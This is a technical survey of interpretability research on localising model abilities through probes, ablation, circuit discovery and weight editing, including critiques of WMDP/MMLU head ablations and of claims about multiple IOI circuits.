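Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when each step happens in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the residual stream to predict the answer to ARC questions. Then they shuffled the labels without moving the options, so the first option might be labelled C instead of A.

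At the line break after the last option, the probes could still predict the chosen answer's position in the list, but their accuracy on its letter collapsed. Just before the model answered, the reverse was true. The models apparently choose an option soon after reading the list and look up its letter later. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. However, Wong and colleagues report that patching experiments support the same order.

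An ablation could produce the same wrong letter by interrupting either the model's choice of answer or its lookup of the matching letter. If it interrupts the lookup, the model has already chosen the right answer but fails to give its letter.

### Heads shared by WMDP and MMLU

This ambiguity is most serious when the knowledge is dangerous. Bair and colleagues applied their search to WMDP, a four-option test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After they set aside the universal heads in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, one or two heads shared by all three subjects accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. Ablating one of these heads reduced accuracy on WMDP and MMLU to about 25%, while average accuracy on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC Challenge held steady.

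If a developer had searched with the biology questions alone, the head they found would have looked specific to hazardous biology, and removing it would have looked like a way to make the model safe. The model would score at chance on the questions and still seem fluent, but it might well explain the same hazardous facts to anyone who asked for them in a sentence.

Bair and colleagues call these heads "knowledge-based multiple-choice heads" and suggest that small models may rely on mechanisms tied to the format. The ARC result suggests a narrower role, in which the heads may be needed to find the letter of the answer rather than to answer knowledge questions in general. ARC is also a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but its scores held steady after the ablation. The usual ARC evaluation compares the texts of the answers, whereas in MMLU the model has to give a letter, and WMDP is structured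 very similarly to MMLU.

Bair and colleagues found no heads of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, where localisation of hazardous knowledge was weak. The heads for the three subjects overlapped, and no search method they tried produced a large drop. The researchers suggest that heads for specific areas of knowledge may appear only in larger models, but a search that found no strong effect is little evidence that such heads exist.

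Backup heads could also explain the result. The 8B model does have a head that finds the letter, L17H24, but Bick and colleagues obtained their large drop only after removing every other head in the same layer that might have helped, including L17H27. Their recurrent imitation of the model scored 33% on MMLU. Putting the original L17H24 back raised this to 44%, and adding L17H27 raised it to 50%. If the two heads do similar work in the intact model, ablating either one alone would do limited harm.

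### One fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues asked whether a single fact depends on different components in different formats. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France can be tested with an open question, a sentence with a missing word, a question with four options, or a true-or-false statement. They also used questions where the model had to choose the wrong option, and two-step questions that required the fact for one step. The facts came from five relations, including capitals, company headquarters and musicians' instruments.

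For each pair of a fact and a format, they trained a mask, which gives every attention head and MLP neuron a switch. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

Each term penalises a different failing in the selected components:

- **Necessity.** Zeroing them should lower the probability of the right answer to the level of guessing.
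- **Sufficiency.** Restoring their normal activity in a corrupted prompt should bring back the right answer.
- **Specificity.** Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- **Sparsity.** The selection should be as small as possible, with $\beta$ setting how much this matters.

The necessity term is $(p - \tau)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer after ablation. The target $\tau$ is 0 for written answers, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for two. For the formats with options, a further term rewards the mask for moving the lost probability to the wrong options. This helps guard against masks that merely stop the model from naming any option, because the ablated model has to give a wrong answer in the right format to do well on this term.

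Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five wordings of the prompt and tested it on two others. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy on countries' official languages fell by 29% to 89%, compared with at most 8% in other formats. Accuracy on other facts in the same format also changed by no more than 8%. Restoring the components' activity in the corrupted prompt recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern, although the drop for one target was only 10%.

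In the main experiment, a component could belong to only one mask for a given fact, so the masks could not overlap. Without this rule, two masks for the same fact still shared only 5% of their combined neurons on average. Random sets from the same layers shared 0.4%, so the masks had a small common core.

The other facts and other formats serve as controls for different explanations:

| What the ablated components do | Same fact, other formats | Other facts, same format |
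|---|---|---|
| Store the fact for every format | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
| Handle the format for every fact | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Supply this fact in this format | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |

The results match the last row. L17H24 belongs in the middle row. A study using only MMLU questions couldn't have distinguished between the rows.

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models have no single store of facts that all formats share. The masks don't establish this. The specificity term penalises any mask that damages other formats, so the search would have avoided a shared store even if one existed. Patching doesn't establish it either. Suppose early layers look up "Paris" for every format, and different late neurons pass it on for each one. The late neurons' normal activity already contains the answer, so restoring that activity would bring back "Paris" no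 matter where the model had stored the fact.

They reply that a component that passes on only one fact in one format must itself encode which fact that is, so the difference between storing a fact and reading it out doesn't affect their conclusion. But the difference would matter to someone trying to erase the fact. If the fact is in a shared store, erasing it would mean removing that store, because removing the late neurons would block only one path from the store to the output.

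They also have evidence that doesn't depend on masks, from following OLMo-3-7B through 105 versions saved during training. If formats draw on the same stored facts, a model that can give a fact in one format should also give it in any other format it has learned to handle. The model failed to do this in 48% of the 1,031 cases they could test. Some of these failures may reflect difficulty, because recognising Paris among four cities takes less knowledge than recalling it. Facts the model could pick out from a list of options carried over to most other formats only 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it could produce in writing.

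### Recovery through written reasoning

If a model can reach a fact through several formats, reasoning before it answers may let it recover the fact despite an ablation. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by reusing the masks and asking the model to reason step by step first. On questions about which countries famous landmarks are in, ablating Gemma-2-9B's components for the question's format lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first.

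They then ablated the components for a *different* format, choosing for each fact the format whose ablation did the most harm. Direct answers lost at most 8%, while answers with reasoning lost 11% to 31%. It would explain this if the model uses its reasoning to bring up the fact in another form, perhaps by writing that the landmark is in Egypt before choosing an option. Part of the loss may also be due to length, since reasoning makes an answer longer and gives any damage more chances to cause an error.

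Checking only direct answers after trying to remove a fact from a model could mislead an evaluator in the same way as checking only one answer format.

### Using ablation to find out what a benchmark tests

In the usual ablation study, researchers take the benchmark's label for granted and look for the components. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, turned this round and used ablation to estimate which abilities a benchmark requires. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning, recall of details from a passage and recall of stored facts, and had a language model write 2,000 questions for each. They then scored each weight $\theta_j$ by

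$$I_j = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the questions for one ability. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They zeroed the top 1.024% of MLP weights for each ability in turn and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score for ability $a$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{P_b(\text{intact}) - P_b(\text{without } a)}{P_b(\text{intact}) - P_b(\text{guessing})}$$

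where $P_b$ is the score on the benchmark. An AIS of 0.1 means that the model lost a tenth of its advantage over guessing.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the GSM8K score depended most on recall of stored facts, which had an AIS of 0.091. Quantitative reasoning had an AIS of 0.060 and tied for sixth out of ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that a label such as "maths" doesn't adequately describe what a benchmark measures. Their conclusion agrees with the other evidence about GSM8K, but the ranking itself is doubtful.

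All ten sets of questions use the same four-option format, so the weights that rank highest for quantitative reasoning, or for any other ability, will include some that handle four-option questions. Ten human experts matched a sample of the questions to the intended abilities 92% of the time. Their agreement confirms that the questions fit those abilities, but it can't show which of the selected weights are used for reasoning and which for handling the format.

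On MBPP, a test of short Python functions, all ten ablations gave an AIS between 0.09 and 0.13. Kim and colleagues infer that coding draws on a broad range of abilities. The scores would also be nearly equal if the ten ablations removed many of the same weights, or if zeroing any 1% of MLP weights did about this much harm. Counting the weights that the ten sets share would test the first explanation, and ablating random MLP weights would test the second.

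The published scores also don't quite follow the formula. Ablating the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%. Nobody gets GSM8K right by guessing, and Kim and colleagues set its guessing rate to zero, which gives an AIS of 0.04. The published score is 0.060, close to what the formula gives with a guessing rate of 25%, the rate for four-option questions. The discrepancy doesn't change the order of the abilities on GSM8K, but it makes comparisons between benchmarks unreliable.

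### A design that separates format from content

None of this makes localisation hopeless. If researchers vary the format and the content independently, they can tell which one an ablation affects. Suppose a search with multiple-choice chemistry questions has turned up a few heads. Four tests would separate the main explanations:

| What the heads do | Chemistry, answer by letter | Chemistry, answer in words | Geography, answer by letter | Copying a colour, answer by letter |
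|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall chemistry | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Match answers to letters | Falls | Holds | Falls | Falls |
| Recall chemistry only for letter questions | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Support language in general | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

In the colour test from Wong and colleagues, the model is given the sentence "This object is white" and asked to pick the object's colour from four options. An earlier version named real objects, such as a yellow banana, but a model might answer those from memory. Without the object's name, the model only has to find the right option and give its letter. If ablating the heads ruins performance on this test, the heads can't be specific to chemistry.

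The details of the comparison matter:

1. **Use facts that the intact model gets right in every format.** Otherwise a low score in one format may reflect difficulty. Elhelo and colleagues required 85% accuracy on questions with options and 75% on written answers. The cost is that the results apply only to facts the model knows well.
2. **Add an intermediate format.** The prompt can list the four options but ask for the answer in words. If ablation harms this version as much as the one with letters, the heads help the model to use a list of options. If it harms only the version with letters, they help to find the letter.
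3. **Shuffle the options and their labels.** A head that favours "A", or whichever option comes first, can otherwise pass for one that recognises the right answer.
4. **Measure each drop as a share of the advantage over guessing.** A fall from 85% to 55% removes half of that advantage when there are four options, but only about a third when guessing scores nothing.
5. **Search in each format separately.** If the heads found with letter questions also matter for written answers, and the reverse, the case for a shared location is much stronger.

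The drops can then be split into parts. For content $c$ and format $f$,

$$\text{drop}_{c,f} = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_f + \gamma_{c,f}$$

where $\mu$ is the average drop, $\alpha_c$ is the extra drop for that content, $\beta_f$ is the extra drop for that format, and $\gamma_{c,f}$ is whatever is peculiar to the combination. Suppose ablation removes 80% of the model's advantage on chemistry by letter, 76% on geography by letter, 6% on chemistry in words and 2% on geography in words. The average is 41%. Format moves the drop up or down by 37 points and content by only 2, so the heads serve the format, even though the study set out to find chemistry.

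Elhelo and colleagues applied the same split to the intact OLMo-3-7B, using the log-probability of the right answer instead of a drop. In the final model, the fact accounted for 35% of the variation, the format for 3%, the particular combination of fact and format for 23%, and differences between wordings for the remaining 39%.

Including several formats in the search doesn't guarantee that it will find what they have in common. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relations, such as opposites, plurals and cause and effect. Each appeared in three formats: examples in English, examples involving another language, and multiple choice. A typical prompt gives "hot → cold" and "big → small" and asks the model to continue after "clean". They searched for heads in two ways:

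- **By effect.** They patched each head's usual output into prompts with scrambled examples, such as "house → cold", and measured how far this restored the right answer, averaging over all three formats.
- **By similarity.** They compared each head's outputs across 1,050 prompts and looked for heads whose outputs were alike whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format.

In all four models, the two searches shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top 20.

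For example, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". They summed the outputs that the top heads had produced on prompts about opposites, and inserted the sum into the model. For the heads found by effect, the sum from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. The sum from French examples instead favoured the beginnings of French words, and the sum from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. For the heads found by similarity, the sum raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases.

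The heads with the largest measured effects therefore represented a good deal of the format as well as the relation, and the search by effect mostly missed heads that represented the relation more consistently. The more consistent heads weren't always better at steering the model, and they generally had less influence on the answer when the formats matched.

Averaging a head's effect across formats can hide that the effect is specific to one format, because a large drop in one format can outweigh moderate drops in all of them. If removing a head lowers the score by 60 points in one format and not at all in two others, its average drop is 20 points, and it would rank above a head whose removal lowers the score by 15 points in each. Ranking heads by their *smallest* drop across formats would put the second head first. This method could also find no head that matters in every format, which would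 be the correct result if the model relies on separate components for each format.

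## Does each task have one circuit?

Circuits often fail when the wording of the task changes, and even with the prompts fixed, a search can return two circuits that share almost none of their edges. This makes it doubtful that the model handles every example in the same way, or that no other set of components would pass the same tests, as researchers assume when they report "the circuit" for a task. But these results don't show that a model has many separate ways of doing each task, because part of the variety comes from the search methods.

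### Rewording the task

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four template tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition, and sequence completion, in which the model has to continue a repeating list of names. Each variant changed one feature of the prompt. In IOI, for example, they added a third person, put the sentence in the passive, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

They searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant, using EAP-IG, and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. The shortfall is

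$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the circuits found on variants $i$ and $j$, and $D_j$ is the test set for variant $j$. The circuit failed to transfer if the shortfall was larger than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts. Across three models, the 136 pairs of variants gave these results:

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
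|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In one of its large failures, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what one box contains. The circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on prompts about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts about the last box.

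Two tasks may share part of a mechanism even if only one task's circuit works for both. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three. Adding three numbers may require everything that adding two does, plus something more.

Even circuits that failed to transfer had many edges in common. For pairs that failed in both directions, the median overlap (shared edges as a fraction of all the edges in either circuit) was 0.45, so each circuit shared about 62% of its edges with the other. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.03. The median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, so overlap is a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer.

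Sequence completion transferred every time, and no pair of addition variants failed in both directions. But the addition variants were all direct requests, such as "How much is 20 plus 40?" The stripped-down Llama model of Mamidanna and colleagues also handled a direct request but failed when the same sum appeared in a story or a line of Python. Addition circuits may therefore work across small changes in wording but fail on larger ones.

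### One circuit for two tasks

A search that averages over many prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by searching on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tasks' own circuits could not do each other's work:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
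| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, so someone who believed the mixture was a single task would have found nothing wrong. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

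These figures also show that faithfulness only loosely determines which edges belong in a circuit. All three circuits were the same size, and only 43% of the mixed circuit's edges came from the addition circuit. The mixed circuit therefore lacked more than half of the addition circuit's edges, yet it matched that circuit's score on addition. A typical circuit probably contains many edges that hardly affect the score and that the search includes to reach a set number of edges.

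### Templates and samples

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division by searching for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates for IOI and greater-than, and for all three tasks in Pythia-160M. The near-zero overlap between groups contrasts with the figures from Rai and colleagues, who averaged over hundreds of prompts and mostly used larger models.

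Circuits can vary even more when researchers search for them at the level of single neurons. Li and Subramani found that the neurons that recur across examples of a task make up only a small part of the circuit for any one example.

Before attributing such differences to the wording, researchers need to know the resampling variance, which is how much circuits differ when only the sample of prompts changes. To measure it, Wu and colleagues took four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each, and compared the results. They did this separately for each template, so any disagreement had to come from the particular words in the prompts or from the search.

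Their replacement for EAP-IG weights each gradient by how far the activation moves:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

where $M$ is the output measure, $x^k$ is a point on the path between the two prompts, and $a^k$ is the activation at that point. To see the difference, imagine an activation that rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path and then stays there. The output rises with it one for one until the activation reaches 0.9, then levels off, so the true effect is 0.9. The slope is 1 for only 9% of the path, and EAP-IG estimates an effect of 0.09. An edge with a steady effect of 0.5 would rank above it. The new formula gives 0.9 and 0.5, which puts the edges in the right order. But it cannot make different templates use the same circuit.

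Gao and colleagues had trained small coding models in which most weights are zero, and had found that their task circuits were smaller. Wu and colleagues hoped that such sparse models, with few connections to spare, might have to use one circuit for all wordings of a task. They tested this on two tasks, choosing the right quotation mark and choosing between "else" and "elif". As sparsity increased, circuits for different wordings of the same task overlapped more, but circuits for the two different tasks also overlapped more, by a comparable amount. The models may just have been reusing their few remaining connections for everything.

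This dependence on wording makes interventions hard to predict. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. That would help group prompts, but it would also make "each task has one circuit" true by definition. Someone studying where a model does addition would still have to find out how many such tasks addition contains.

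### Backup heads and self-repair

A model may also have several ways to answer the same prompt. The best-known evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who introduced IOI in 2022. They found three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads took over much of the copying. This kind of compensation is called self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, which they called the Hydra effect.

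Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that their response had partly compensated for the ablation.

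A search that ablates one head at a time underrates both groups, since the backups cover for the name movers and have little to do while the name movers are present. Gong and colleagues instead rank each head $u$ by

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The last term is how much the model's output changes when $u$ alone is ablated. The term before it is how much the output changes when $u$ is ablated after the set $S$, here the three name movers, has already been ablated. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

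The evidence outside IOI is weaker. In 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair 11 times, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method chose completed a circuit better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also did better than the model's next-strongest heads of the same type, which is a stricter control.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups switch on at all. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later component, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts a third of whatever that head adds. The total is then 2. Ablating the head removes both the 3 and the subtraction, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. The counterweight has only stopped subtracting because the head's signal is gone, but the smaller drop makes it look as if it compensated.

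To distinguish the two accounts, they asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons step by step from their normal activity to their activity on the opposite statement, with the position on this scale given by $\lambda$, which runs from 1 to −1. They then measured the contribution of each of 81 later units. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak and then respond. Most units instead followed a straight line:

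$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of unit $r$'s contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to the signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative slope. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

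A straight line between intact and opposite activity is good evidence against a sudden switch, though the main experiment covers one task and only units associated with words for truth and falsity. The backups in GPT-2 small fit this account in one respect, because they already contributed 0.57 before any ablation. Both processes could also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that normally suppress the retrieved word gradually stopped doing so.

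A true backup is a second location for the ability, so a developer who wanted to remove the ability would have to find the backup too. A counterweight makes the ablated component look less important than it is, without being a second location.

### Two circuits for the same prompts

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make a stronger claim, that a model contains many circuits for one task and that all of them are active in normal operation. They searched GPT-2 small with a trained mask over its edges, and removed edges carry zero. The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms. The fidelity term rewards circuits that do the task, and the sparsity term rewards small ones. The completeness term rewards circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The overlap term is new, and penalises edges that an earlier circuit already contains.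 On IOI, the search produced these two circuits:

| | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Circuit B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 of the 2,351 edges they contain between them (4.1%). Pairs of circuits with at least 91% accuracy overlapped by 5% to 11% on six grammar tasks, a mixture of those tasks, and a task about Python documentation.

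The overlap is low partly because the search penalized it. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points gave IOI circuits with an overlap of 18.5%. Circuits A and B also had 64% of their components in common, even though they shared few edges. This is mainly because each included about 70% of the model's components, so neither circuit locates IOI in a small part of the network.

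### Why everything else fails

The accuracies in the last column are puzzling. The network outside circuit A has 31,333 edges, including 1,193 of B's 1,289, yet it gets 46% of the prompts right, while B alone gets all of them right. An answer counts as right if the correct name has a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%, and 46% means that the network can no longer do the task.

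Compared with B, the network outside A lacks 96 edges and has 30,140 extra ones. Either change could be responsible.

A few of the 96 shared edges may be vital. Chen and colleagues ran their search 20 times on IOI, each time penalising reused edges. The number of edges common to all the circuits fell to 11 by the sixteenth run and stayed there. Even one common edge would be very unlikely by chance. These 11 edges alone scored over 90%, and three of them scored 86.7%.

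Removing only those three edges from the full model reduced its accuracy to 31%. Removing them from the circuits the search had already found reduced those circuits' average accuracy to 52%. When the search had to avoid the three edges from the start, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy. A and B both score 100%, so they almost certainly share at least some of these edges. If so, they are not two independent ways of doing IOI, which would explain why the network outside A fails.

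Ablating one edge at a time would have missed all three:

| Core edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no edge is indispensable. That is true of each edge separately, but the model needs at least two of the three. This pattern is also hard to explain, because the edges form a single chain from the input to the first MLP, then to head L10H7, then to the output. Cutting any one edge breaks the chain, so the harm from cutting a second must involve other routes through the same components.

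They also found good circuits without the core when they split IOI by the order of the names, but splitting the prompts this way makes the task easier. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is the first name. If every prompt has this order, a circuit can succeed by always outputting the first name (or the second, if every prompt has the opposite order), without detecting which name appears twice.

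**The extra edges.** The network outside A could also fail because of what it contains. In this made-up model, A and B share no edges at all. Each adds 2 to the logit difference, and everything else subtracts 3:

| What is left running | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 | Right |
| A alone | 2 | Right |
| B alone | 2 | Right |
| Everything except A | −1 | Wrong |
| Everything except B | −1 | Wrong |

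Circuits A and B each pass the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity, even though either can do the task without the other. Both results hold because the model needs both circuits to outweigh its other components when those are active, but only one once the other components are zero-ablated. In this case, neither circuit fully explains how the intact model gets the answer.

The 31% accuracy is a sign that something similar happens in GPT-2 small. A model that had only lost the relevant information should score about 50%, so a score well below that means the remaining edges tend to favour the wrong name.

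The failure of the remaining network is also less informative than it looks, because the search optimizes for it. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains that the completeness term pushes the remaining network towards random predictions. The search can satisfy this term by including only a few edges whose removal ruins performance, so the 46% doesn't show that all 1,158 edges in A are necessary. Since 11 edges score over 90%, most of the others may be unnecessary for this test, and we would learn little about how the model works from a low overlap between two sets of such edges.

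### Several tasks, redundancy or an artefact

The findings so far allow three explanations, which predict different results:

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| One task name covers several tasks | Circuits agree for similar prompts and differ for dissimilar ones |
| The model is redundant | Removing either circuit does little harm, but removing both ruins performance |
| The search finds subsets that the intact model doesn't use | The circuits work only under the particular ablation and score used in the search |

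The idea that one name covers several tasks fits the results on rewording best. Rai and colleagues tried to find the hidden tasks automatically by grouping prompts that seemed to rely on the same edges, then searching for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of the seven, the new circuits also divided clearly, each working for its own variant. Random grouping produced a division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping, so it seems to detect only the clearest differences.

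Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that found this when it changed the input statistics but not the task, and that called the apparent difference "phantom specialisation". The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* itself, however, could not replace one another. Comparing lists of edges can't show whether two circuits carry out the same computation, so each has to be tested on the other's prompts.

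Redundancy explains the backup heads, at least where they do take over. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also cites evidence from Llama-2 7B, where several parallel pathways write the answer during step-by-step reasoning. The amount of redundancy may depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

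But redundancy doesn't explain circuits A and B. If B were a working alternative in the intact model, the model could still do the task after A was removed, but it fails. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits, unlike backups, are all active in normal operation, but running each circuit alone with everything else set to zero can't establish this.

Several results suggest that much of the variety comes from the search. One is the three-edge circuit, whose only attention head is L10H7. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a "negative name mover", which normally lowers the score of the right name. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. If it lowers the score of every name it reads, it will lower the repeated name's score most, because that name appears twice, and the right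 name will end up with the higher score. This would explain the 86.7%, and would mean the circuit gets the answer from a head that works against the answer in the intact model.

The circuit found also depends on the replacement value. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer. With counterfactual values, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. With zeros, they averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every run. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that zeroing neurons' activity and replacing it with values from other prompts gave completely different results for the same neurons.

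The training target also affects how much a task's circuits overlap. Using another method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to favour the right name with circuits trained to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6% with the narrow target and 34% with the broad one. They think the broad target retains edges unrelated to IOI. That may be true, but the broad target also rules out circuits that reach the right answer in a way the model doesn't.

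Their mathematical argument points in the same direction. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount, at most $B$ in size, to each of $D$ measured outputs, and that we ignore differences smaller than $\delta$. The number of distinguishable results from circuits with $s$ edges is then at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

If there are more possible circuits than possible results, at least two circuits must give nearly the same result. There are more than $10^{2000}$ ways to choose 1,158 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. If each prompt could produce ten distinguishable results, 1,000 prompts would allow $10^{1000}$ combinations, so a great many circuits would have matching results. With 3,000 such prompts, the argument would no longer guarantee even one matching pair. It also shows only that two circuits match each other, while the proof assumes that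 they match the full model. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect several circuits to pass a narrow test, but weaker reason to think that the model uses them all.

Partial ablation would be a stricter test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that if the parts outside a circuit don't matter, removing only some of their activity should be as harmless as removing all of it. It predicts that most circuits found with trained masks would fail this test. In the made-up model above, circuit A gives the right answer when everything else is set to zero. But if B stays at zero while the remaining parts gradually return, the answer becomes wrong once they pass two-thirds of their normal strength.

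## Does a location found this way predict the effect of editing the model?

If a capability or fact is located in a set of components, changing those components should alter it more cleanly than changing others. Editing a model's weights can therefore independently test a location found by ablation or patching. Most locations have done badly on this test, because edits elsewhere often work just as well. But changing a model's answer is fairly easy, and location seems to matter more when the change has to last.

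### Locating facts and rewriting them

The first clear challenge came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. To locate each fact they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that relies on noise:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which is 92.3%.
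2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Run the noised prompt again with the normal MLP outputs restored at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the fraction restored:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

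Researchers usually take the layers with the largest effect to be where the model stores the fact.

Hase and colleagues then edited the facts with ROME, which changes one matrix in one MLP to make the model give a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the edits achieved on average 99% of the possible rise in the false answer's probability. The average was above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last, even though tracing had located many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

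Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to rewrite there (correlation −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because edits nearly always worked outside the last layer. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from that layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activity instead of tracing. They also tested four other editing goals, including erasing a fact, where knowing its location should be especially useful. Across these goals and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation.

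### Good layers for editing

Later work suggests that some layers are good for editing almost any fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing each fact at its best layer, found by trying every layer, with editing all facts at one fixed layer. On the dataset that Hase and colleagues had used, the fixed layer scored 98.7% in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% in two newer models, compared with 100% for the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger on a set of biographies, where the fixed layer scored 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and the best layer for each fact scored 89.0%.

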